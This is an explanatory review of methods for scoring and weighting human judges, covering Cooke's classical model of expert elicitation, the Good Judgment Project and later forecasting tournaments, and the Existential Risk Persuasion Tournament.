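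Subtracting the judge's average error across all tasks gives biased results if the tasks differ even mildly. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the other 71 tasks only to learn a curve that predicts human scores from the judge's scores. They apply the curve to the target task, measure how far its predictions are from the human scores on the 40 labelled items, and subtract that difference. This gave narrower margins of error than using the target task's labels alone with the judge's raw scores. If the curve fits the target task badly, the margins widen, but the final subtraction still keeps the estimate unbiased. That step cannot be done without human scores from the target task.

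## Experts weighted by test questions: Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts often need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how far radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident or how much a melting ice sheet will raise sea levels. They ask experts, who often disagree. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts on questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who did well. He called this the classical model, by analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it with more than a hundred panels, on subjects from food poisoning to the volcano on Montserrat.

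The experts answer these seed questions with ranges of numbers rather than the labels crowd workers give to gold questions. Almost nobody finds out the answers to the target questions.

### Two scores for each expert

For every seed and target question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, quote a seed question from a panel on food-borne illness: of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef from 2016, how many tested positive for Salmonella? The answer was 200. Experts don't have to know such a figure, but their ranges should reflect how unsure they are.

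If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. Over 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose the real counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the expert's 90% ranges caught only 12 of the 20 true values. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula for the mismatch:

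2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share of true values in each of the four ranges, and s is the observed share. For this expert, the mismatch is

40 × [2 × 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.45)] ≈ 12.4

If the expert's percentiles were right, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 0.6% of the time, according to the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That p-value, 0.006, is the expert's statistical accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect.

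The score depends on the number of test questions. This expert would score 0.10 with the same proportions over ten questions, a typical number. The score also falls more for overconfidence than for caution. An expert whose 90% ranges caught all 20 true values, ten on each side of the median, would score 0.24 even though the ranges were too wide.

Cautious experts can therefore get respectable accuracy scores with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores informativeness. This second score measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are, compared with spreading them evenly over a background range. That range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, widened to include the true value if necessary, plus 10% at each end. On a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who puts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Narrowing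 them to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.15.

### From scores to weights

Experts whose statistical accuracy reaches a cutoff are weighted in proportion to their accuracy multiplied by their informativeness, and the rest get no weight. Accuracy scores often differ between experts by several orders of magnitude and informativeness by a factor of about three, so accuracy mostly determines the weights. To set the cutoff, the analyst treats the weighted combination of experts as if it were another expert. The software tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combination the highest product of accuracy and informativeness on the seed questions.

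Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel of nine experts who estimated how much damage ship-borne invasive species had done to the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions asked about quantities that government agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial fish catch in 2006. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in a hundred million, and seven of them got no weight. The other two had accuracy scores of 0.45 and 0.10, but the less accurate one gave much narrower ranges. Multiplying each one's accuracy score by a score for narrowness gave 0.124 and 0.068, so they got 65% and 35% of the weight. On the seed questions, this pool had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a pool that weighted all nine experts equally. On the target questions, the two pools had similar medians, but the equal-weight pool's ranges were 34% wider on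 average.

The cutoff can exclude good experts too. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports scores for 11 experts on an invasive fish. Nine had accuracy scores above 0.05, the usual threshold in hypothesis testing, but one expert with a score of 0.76 got all the weight. Two others had slightly higher products of accuracy and informativeness, but their accuracy scores, 0.62 and 0.53, were below the cutoff. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert with no weight may have had nothing to add to the others' contributions, and still helps to set the background range.

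They also warn against reading much into differences between accuracy scores when both are above 0.05. In one example, two experts give identical 90% ranges on ten questions. The first scores 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, and the second scores 0.39. The second expert scores lower only because four of their medians were exactly right, and the rules count a true value that equals the median as falling below it. The weights don't fit this advice well, because they would treat the first expert as about twice as good as the second.

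The pool averages the experts' probability distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range that is just as narrow and that both experts considered very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. This choice can matter more than the weights. On the ground beef question, 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted pools were both close to the true value of 200. Across 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that of an equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging distributions, even though testing the weights on the same questions used to set them gave them an advantage.

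None of these steps changes an expert's answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers took "calibration" to mean adjusting experts' answers as one adjusts an instrument. If an expert's 90% ranges catch only 60% of the true values, the analyst reduces the expert's weight but doesn't widen the ranges on the target questions. Selecting and weighting experts without correcting them assumes less about what carries over from the seed questions to the target questions, but it leaves shared bias in place. If every expert's estimates are half the true value, the pool's estimate will be too low whatever the weights are. The seed questions would reveal this bias, but the model has no step for correcting it.

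### Results from 33 studies

Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The 320 experts were established specialists in the subjects they were asked about, but only 87 of them (27%) had statistical accuracy above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

Reputation is a poor way to identify good experts, so testing them gives an organiser information that their CVs and colleagues can't. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance on test questions.

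Colson and Cooke compared performance-weighted pools with equal-weight pools, scoring each by the product of its accuracy and informativeness. On the seed questions used to set the weights, the performance-weighted pool scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because the analysts had chosen the cutoff to maximise that product on the same questions.

An out-of-sample test is more informative. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions, scored both pools on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible 80/20 split. They then divided the performance-weighted pool's average score by the equal-weight pool's. This ratio, their "Out-of-Sample Validity Index", was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two kinds of pool were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur less than one time in a thousand.

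The advantage came entirely from informativeness. Out of sample, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools but only about 75% as statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher on the same index in 42 of them. Average statistical accuracy was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Neither figure is bad, since an expert whose percentiles are exactly right would average about 0.5.

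Whether this is an improvement depends on how the ranges will be used. Because the two scores are multiplied, a pool can offset a 20% loss of accuracy with a 25% gain in informativeness, a trade that a decision-maker may not accept. Someone choosing between research projects may prefer narrow ranges, but for deciding how high to build a sea wall, extreme values that fall outside the range may matter more, and these results don't favour performance weights for that purpose.

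*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern when it applied the classical model to 58 people in eight groups, who had answered 13 questions about future monitoring results on the Great Barrier Reef. Performance weights did not improve the groups' median statistical accuracy, which was 0.36 with equal weights, even on the questions used to set the weights. Performance weights with a cutoff did make the pools more informative, raising their median informativeness score from 1.14 to between 1.56 and 1.68.

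Hemming and colleagues also show that small changes can greatly alter the accuracy score. The highest possible score on 13 questions was 0.93, but the best individual scored 0.53 because one more true value fell outside that person's ranges. The true answer to two of the questions was zero, which the software had trouble handling. Replacing those zeros with a tiny positive number raised the median accuracy of nearly every kind of pool from 0.36 or less to above 0.53.

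### The dispute over validation

The argument about out-of-sample performance began in 2008, when Robert Clemen asked whether weights set on some questions would help on others. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the answer to the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies in 2008, but no significant difference across 40 studies in 2009.

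Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it a 20% chance. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times, and each expert's weight is proportional to the probability that they gave to this sequence. Both get half the weight, so the pool gives heads and tails 50% each. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses fit the first expert four times as well as the second, so the first gets 80% of the weight. The pool's probability of tails falls to

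0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

and the test then scores the pool on the missing tail. The same thing happens in reverse with heads. Over ten tosses, the pool's likelihood is about a hundredth of what it would have been with the original weights.

Cooke is right that removing a question biases the test, because it tends to increase the weight of whoever answered that question badly. But the bias is large only if a single question can shift the weights a lot, and in real studies it can. In a nuclear safety study with 23 seed questions, one expert's weight could be anywhere from 41% to 100%, depending on which question was removed. This sensitivity is a problem for the weights as well as the test, because an analyst who had picked slightly different seed questions might have relied on different people.

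Other researchers divided the seed questions into larger groups. In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, Cooke set the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible division in 62 studies, and performance weights did better overall in 45. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the true value in 74% of their 75 million predictions, though these overlap heavily because they reuse the same questions. Colson and Cooke later corrected some minor errors in Eggstaff's code and used it for their own analysis. They also report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ considerably from those in the original studies, so some of the disagreement may come from programming.

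Proponents of the model have also changed their minds about how to divide the seed questions. In 2013, Cooke recommended using less than half of them to set the weights and keeping at least eight, preferably nine, for the test. With ten seed questions, that leaves one or two for setting the weights. In 2017, Colson and Cooke instead recommended using most of the questions to set the weights. They had a good reason, because weights based on one or two questions are erratic and look little like the ones a study would use, but the choice of split also affects how strong the evidence for the model looks.

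| Share of seed questions that set the weights | Studies in which performance weights won (of 33) | Probability of at least that many wins by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 19 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 22 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 26 | 0.0007 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.002 |

Performance weights won more often than they lost at every size, so the direction of the result seems fairly secure. The 0.0007 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is close to the best result from several reasonable ways of dividing the questions. When a study has ten questions, an 80% share leaves only two for each test. A very overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time, would be right on both questions 36% of the time.

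Using all ten questions doesn't fully solve this. In Cooke's simulations, that overconfident expert outscored an expert with perfect percentiles 24% of the time on five questions and 14% of the time on ten. Even 50 questions did not reliably distinguish a perfect expert from one whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true values. Seed questions can identify badly overconfident experts, but a panel would need a very long test to rank its better members.

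### Where the weights helped and where they failed

Colson and Cooke examined two studies in detail, one with good out-of-sample performance and one with poor. In both, performance weights had looked better on the questions used to set them.

The good one, Biol_Agents, had 12 experts and 12 seed questions. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the performance-weighted pool scored about twice as high as the equal-weight pool on the remaining questions, and its lead grew as more questions were used for the weights. The poor one, San Diego, had eight experts and ten seed questions. With the same 80% split, its performance-weighted pool scored less than half as high as the equal-weight pool, and it also scored lower at every other split.

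The best expert in Biol_Agents had a statistical accuracy of 0.31, while the best in San Diego had only 0.03. San Diego's weighted pool still reached 0.88 on the questions that set its weights. The experts' errors may have happened to offset each other on those questions, but there is little reason to expect that on new ones. This is only a plausible explanation, because Colson and Cooke did not investigate the causes.

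In the other studies, weighting seems to help mainly when the panel includes a good expert, because the weights let the pool rely on that person. The accuracy of a panel's best expert correlated at 0.50 with the out-of-sample index. The typical index was 1.54 when the best expert scored above 0.05 and 1.14 otherwise. About a fifth of the 33 panels had no expert who scored above 0.05. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions was clearly related to the index.

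### Skill or luck

Differences between experts on ten questions could be mostly luck. An expert may be tired or distracted, or the questions may happen to suit someone else. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 2020 by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among the experts on the same panel. This created imaginary experts who each had a mixture of the real experts' answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

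If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look much like the shuffled ones. A real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Real panels also had a wider spread of scores than shuffled ones, and their lowest scores were especially low. So experts who gave poor ranges on some questions tended to give poor ranges on others. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

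This is good evidence that skill persists across seed questions, and it doesn't depend on how anyone divides them. But Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting luck as the explanation means rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even when a ten-question test measures the differences too imprecisely to produce useful weights. Errors may also cancel out more in a larger group.

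The weights in one of their own examples were very imprecise. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible selection of 13 questions, and eight experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method and not any particular set of weights, but a decision-maker has to use a particular set.

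### From seed questions to target questions

All of these tests use experts' scores on some seed questions to weight their answers to other seed questions. The model is meant to weight their answers to the target questions, and analysts have rarely been able to check how well it does that. According to Colson and Cooke, the targets were later observed in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 that followed. Two studies are far too few to show whether the weights generally help on target questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-validation results might not extend to the targets if experts' scores depend on something specific to answering the seed questions.

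The available evidence suggests that skill on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge seed questions, such as the population of Venice. They cite a 1988 study by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, which found that experts did no better than other people on such questions and that their scores didn't predict their performance in their own fields. A general-knowledge test would also be a poor way to choose people to review AI-written code or proofs.

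The format of the question also matters. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared experts' skill at giving percentiles for single quantities with their skill at judging how strongly quantities depend on each other. The two skills were negatively related, so weights based on one task would have tended to favour the wrong people for the other. Hanea and Nane recommend that seed questions have exactly the same format as target questions.

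Practitioners try to keep the seed questions close to the targets in subject and time. The best seed questions call for predictions in the target's own field, with answers that will appear soon after the experts respond. Hanea and Nane give the example of a panel that meets in November to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. If an official report on recent vaccination rates is due in December, its figures make good seed questions. When such questions aren't available, practitioners usually settle for past values from the same field or predictions from a neighbouring one. Past values from a neighbouring field are a last resort, partly because experts may remember them or look them up.

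Sometimes the target is too new for closely matching seed questions to exist. One panel estimated the effects of a parasite on an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. The analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species. Another panel assessed a possible invasion of Lake Erie by Asian carp. Most of its 15 seed questions were about fish already living there. For example, experts estimated the total weight of walleye in the lake and the share of round goby in the diet of yellow perch. Another question was how many kilograms of Asian carp crews would catch in nearby waterways in 2012. These questions test whether experts understand the lake's food web and can judge their own uncertainty about it, but not whether they can predict what happens to the food web when a new species arrives.

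Seed questions should also require the same kind of reasoning as the targets, not just recall. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, while Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 if the panel has a full day and no more than 35 target questions. They advise trying out the questions on one or two specialists, who then can't serve on the panel because they have seen the questions. Analysts can also mix seed and target questions. Experts may recognise seed questions about the past, but those about the future look much like the targets.

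Suitable seed questions are hard to find even in a field with plenty of data. The Great Barrier Reef is one of the world's most closely monitored ecosystems, yet Hemming and colleagues struggled to write questions about it whose answers would be known within three to six months. They ask how different seed questions can be from the target questions before scores on them stop predicting performance. We can't tell from the cross-validation studies, because their training and test questions come from the same set.

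The Great Lakes panel's predictions for 2025 may soon provide a small test. The experts predicted that year's values for the same quantities used as seed questions for 2006, including the commercial catch and the number of days people would spend fishing. Analysts can compare those predictions with the official figures. But they can never check the panel's main result, an estimated loss of $138 million a year, against observations, because it depends on what the lakes would have been like if the invasive species had never arrived.

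## Forecasters whose accuracy persists: the Good Judgment Project and later tests

Experts on Cooke's panels take short tests, and the answers to their target questions almost never become known. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems because the same people answer dozens or hundreds of questions about world events, and most of the answers are known within months. Researchers can therefore pick the best forecasters on one batch and see how they do on the next.

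### The tournament and the Brier score

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament between five academic teams. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters took part and made well over a million predictions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

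IARPA wrote the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities until the outcome was known.

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). Tetlock, in *How much better can we get*, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 90% likely:

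- If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.62.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.50 whether or not the event happens. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who forecast in both of the Good Judgment Project's first two years. They averaged 0.30, while giving equal odds to every option would have scored 0.53.

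Each season of the project lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of a season, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams for the next season. Rank was the only criterion, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

### How long the advantage lasted

Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had attempted about 15 of them on average. They then followed both groups through the other 174 questions. The gap between the groups lasted the whole two years and averaged 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of forecasters' scores on a single question. Picking the groups in hindsight would have given a gap of about 0.9, if forecasters' averages follow a bell curve. Part of the early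 lead was therefore luck, but selecting forecasters on their early scores still captured more than half of the gap that hindsight would have given.

Over all 199 questions, the internal consistency of people's scores was 0.88, which estimates how closely the scores would correlate with scores on another 199 questions of the same kind. The usual formula for predicting the consistency of a shorter test gives 0.5 to 0.6 for 25 questions and 0.3 to 0.4 for ten. Cooke's panels typically use about ten questions, although his experts give ranges, which may carry more information than single probabilities.

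Superforecasters seemed to do even better. People chosen for extreme scores usually fall back towards the average, because some were lucky and the luck doesn't repeat. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, also from the project, reports no such fall among superforecasters two years in a row. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, does describe some falling back, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

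The 0.65 correlation and the 70% repeat rate are hard to reconcile if ability is the only thing that persists. At that correlation, a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average one year should be 1.3 standard deviations better the next. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of the top 2% would make the top 2% again. That assumption is crude for such extreme scores, but 27% is far below 70%. Something probably helped the superforecasters after their selection, and the elite teams are the obvious candidate.

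### Selection, teams and effort

Superforecasters were both selected and placed in elite teams, so comparing them with other forecasters can't separate the effects of selection and teamwork. Members of these teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Their flattering title may also have motivated them. Mellers and colleagues left superforecasters out of their main analysis because their experience was so different, though including them did not change the results.

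The evidence on ordinary forecasters is easier to interpret because the project randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training. Mellers and colleagues then tested how well several kinds of information predicted the forecasters' accuracy.

| Information about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 | 10% |
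| Training and teamwork | 0.34 | 12% |
| Frequency of updating and time spent deliberating | 0.54 | 29% |
| All of the above | 0.64 | 41% |

They fitted these correlations to the same data they were predicting, so the figures for new forecasters would be lower.

About 12% of the differences in accuracy came from conditions the experimenters set (second row), which matters to anyone using a judge's score to predict accuracy elsewhere. A forecaster who spent two years on a good team would look persistently accurate partly because of the team, and would presumably lose some of that accuracy after leaving it.

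Effort mattered more than traits or teams. The best predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, which correlated with it at 0.49, compared with 0.22 for intelligence. But when Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Much of a good forecaster's advantage therefore came from following the news and revising. Someone who gives a single verdict on finished work has no news to follow, so a tournament score probably overstates how much of a forecaster's advantage would carry over to that task.

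The forecasters were also an unusual group. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests before starting, and on a short test of reflective thinking they scored about as well as MIT students. Their payment of a few hundred dollars didn't depend on accuracy. The analysis included only those who stayed for both years and made at least 30 predictions. Reviewers who take the work mainly for the money may be less consistent.

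### Probability training and a reanalysis

The project's best-known intervention was a training module of about an hour that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for biases such as wishful thinking. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) assigned the training at random, so a difference between trained and untrained forecasters is good evidence that the training caused it. Among the 743 forecasters in the later analysis, accuracy correlated at 0.17 with training and 0.30 with teamwork. Kokotajlo reports that the benefit of training lasted all four years. Trained forecasters also made more predictions per question, so part of the benefit may have come from extra effort.

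Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, question whether these gains reflect better foresight. They argue that the usual way of averaging Brier scores ignores timing. The average starts from a person's first forecast on a question, so people can improve their scores by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. It also weights early and late errors equally, whereas Schuler and colleagues want late errors to count for more because forecasting gets easier as information comes in.

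Suppose a question is open for three days and the event happens. One forecaster says 90%, 90% and then 50%, and another says 50%, 90% and then 90%. Both average 0.18 on the ordinary score, where lower is better. If the days are weighted 1, 2 and 3, the first forecaster scores 0.26 and the second 0.10. A third forecaster who stays silent until the last day and then says 90% gets 0.02 on the ordinary score, the best of the three.

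Schuler and colleagues applied several such scores to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from all four years. Using their preferred score, which raises the weight steadily over time, they conclude that training and teamwork may not improve foresight. The finding that training improved ordinary Brier scores still stands, but the reason for the improvement is less clear. If trained forecasters waited longer before answering, for example, their ordinary scores would improve without any gain in foresight.

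Their score isn't obviously the right one either. They prefer it partly because it gives superforecasters better scores than other rules do, but the project had chosen most superforecasters using a version of the Brier score. A government that wants early warning may also care more about the first forecast than the last. Their simulations are a better argument, because the true foresight of each simulated forecaster was known, and scores that included timing measured it more accurately than the ordinary Brier score.

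### Past accuracy compared with intelligence

IARPA later ran a second tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with one season in 2018 and another in 2019. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used it to compare past accuracy and trait tests as ways to find good forecasters. The first season had 188 questions and 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts. The second had 398 questions and 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk. Because the two seasons had different participants, the study measures whether accuracy persists within a season of about eight months, not from one season to the next.

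Himmelstein and colleagues estimated each person's skill with a relative of the item-difficulty models used in crowdsourcing:

accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error

Here t is the time left until the answer is known. Typical accuracy on a question rises from b₀ long before the answer is known to b₁ at the end, and b₂ sets how quickly it rises. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how strongly the question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. Skill is latent, which means nobody observes it directly and the model infers it from many answers. Forecasters get more credit for good answers given early on hard questions than for equally good answers given late on easy ones.

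Researchers used the earlier questions in each season to predict forecasters' accuracy on the last 64 questions of the first season and the last 98 of the second.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with later accuracy, first season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and other traits | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past accuracy, simple average | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past accuracy, latent-skill model | 0.41 | 0.55 |
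| Latent-skill model plus traits | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Past accuracy was clearly a better predictor than traits, and adding traits to it didn't improve the predictions. The correlations were probably lower in the first season because the volunteers answered only 14 questions each on average, while the paid workers answered 55.

Still, a correlation of 0.41 explains only 17% of the variance in later accuracy, and 0.55 explains 30%. Himmelstein and colleagues also report much higher figures, 57% and 53%, but these are shares of the estimated stable differences between forecasters, after the model has set aside the noise in individual forecasts. The 17% and 30% figures are a better guide to how closely someone's next few dozen answers will follow their record.

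Traits help predict accuracy mainly before forecasters have a track record. In both seasons, past performance predicted later accuracy better than traits did once 20 questions had closed. In the first season, performance was predictive at first because of how many forecasts people had made, and their accuracy became the better predictor only after about 40 questions.

Weighting forecasters by estimated skill also improved the crowd's combined forecast, lowering its Brier score from 0.271 to 0.238 in the first season and from 0.339 to 0.324 in the second. Weights based only on traits did almost as well in the first season, at 0.239, but produced only about half the gain in the second. More elaborate ways of estimating skill added little, so most of the benefit came from having some reasonable way to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

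### A test that takes an hour

Tournaments are a slow way to find good judges. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to find them with a test that takes an hour to sit. The test includes reasoning tasks, such as continuing a pattern, revising a probability in light of new evidence, and applying a rule for choosing between options. Another task checks whether people mistake 9 in 100 for a bigger proportion than 1 in 10. The test also includes real forecasting questions on a wide variety of events. These take a month or more to resolve, so the organiser has to wait at least that long for a full score. The scoring compares people's forecasts with earlier forecasts by others, so the organiser doesn't need to run a tournament alongside the test.

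The top 20% of people who took the hour-long test forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. Two thirds of the superforecasters who took it scored above the 75th percentile. That is a good result for such a short test, but an organiser who kept only the top quarter would have rejected the other third. The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than elite ones.

The main result is that the test explains 75% of the "variance in forecasters' accuracy". The abstract doesn't specify whether this is observed or latent accuracy, but it is probably latent, like the 57% and 53% from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Explaining 75% of the variance in observed accuracy would require test scores to correlate at 0.87 with people's results, which is hard to believe for results on a modest number of questions. In the Good Judgment Project, scores on 25 questions had a consistency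 of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so even a perfect measure of skill could explain only 50% to 60% of their variance. Reported figures for the full test also vary, from a little over 60% to 75%, with the reasoning tasks alone explaining about 40%.

Researchers have also built adaptive versions of such tests, which save time by choosing the next task based on a person's earlier answers. In a second data set, scores on the selected tasks were strongly related to accuracy on forecasts that the designers hadn't used to build the test.

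### Other subjects and the direction of errors

Forecasters' rankings carried over between parts of the same tournament. Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region (the eurozone, Latin America, China and so on), by how long they stayed open, and by whether they had two possible answers or more. People who did well on one group tended to do well on the others, and a single factor captured much of the variation. This is better evidence of carry-over than most crowdsourcing or expert panels provide, because someone who predicts Latin American elections well doesn't necessarily know much about Chinese politics.

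But all these questions were about politics and economics, none stayed open for much more than a year, and forecasters could look up whatever they liked. Himmelstein and colleagues call it an open question whether their results would hold in other domains. They suspect that past performance would be even more informative where people have real expertise, but they didn't test this. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* gives at least one discouraging anecdote, from the CSET Foretell tournament, in which another team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the "top forecaster" team.

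Much less is known about whether a person keeps making errors in the same direction. The Brier score can't reveal this because it squares the errors. Suppose half of all events in some subject happen. A forecaster who always says 70% and one who always says 30% both average 0.58, although the first consistently overestimates and the second underestimates. A person could switch from one habit to the other between subjects without changing their score. Stable Brier rankings therefore support selecting forecasters and giving the better ones more weight, but they don't provide the error rates needed to correct anyone's answers.

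In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) found some overconfidence among the tournament's forecasters. That finding is an average across forecasters, so it doesn't show whether a person who is overconfident about elections is also overconfident about oil prices.

Himmelstein and colleagues tried a rough version of Cooke's approach, a current-affairs quiz in which people also rated their confidence in each answer. They measured overconfidence as a person's average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. People who were more overconfident on the quiz were slightly less accurate forecasters. The correlation was about −0.15 in both seasons, so overconfidence explained roughly 2% of the variance in accuracy. The second season's quiz had only 15 questions and was very unreliable, so a more reliable quiz might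 have predicted accuracy better. Even that quiz would not have shown whether people who were overconfident on it were also overconfident in their forecasts, because the study compared quiz overconfidence only with forecasting accuracy.

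## Forecasts that cannot be scored yet: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so the organisers also asked the same people about the next few years. They hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would help them decide whose long-term forecasts to believe.

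The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered 172 questions about periods ranging from under three years to most of a century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants forecast alone, discussed their forecasts within their own group (superforecasters or experts), joined teams that mixed the two groups, and then read another team's arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

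At the end of the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Months of discussion changed few minds. Some participants later blamed the format, in which people wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when embarrassing feedback was a remote prospect. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run, but not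 for the short run.

The 6% and 1% estimates are not very solid. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may be unusual in other ways. The wording of a question can also affect estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, but nobody had measured it.

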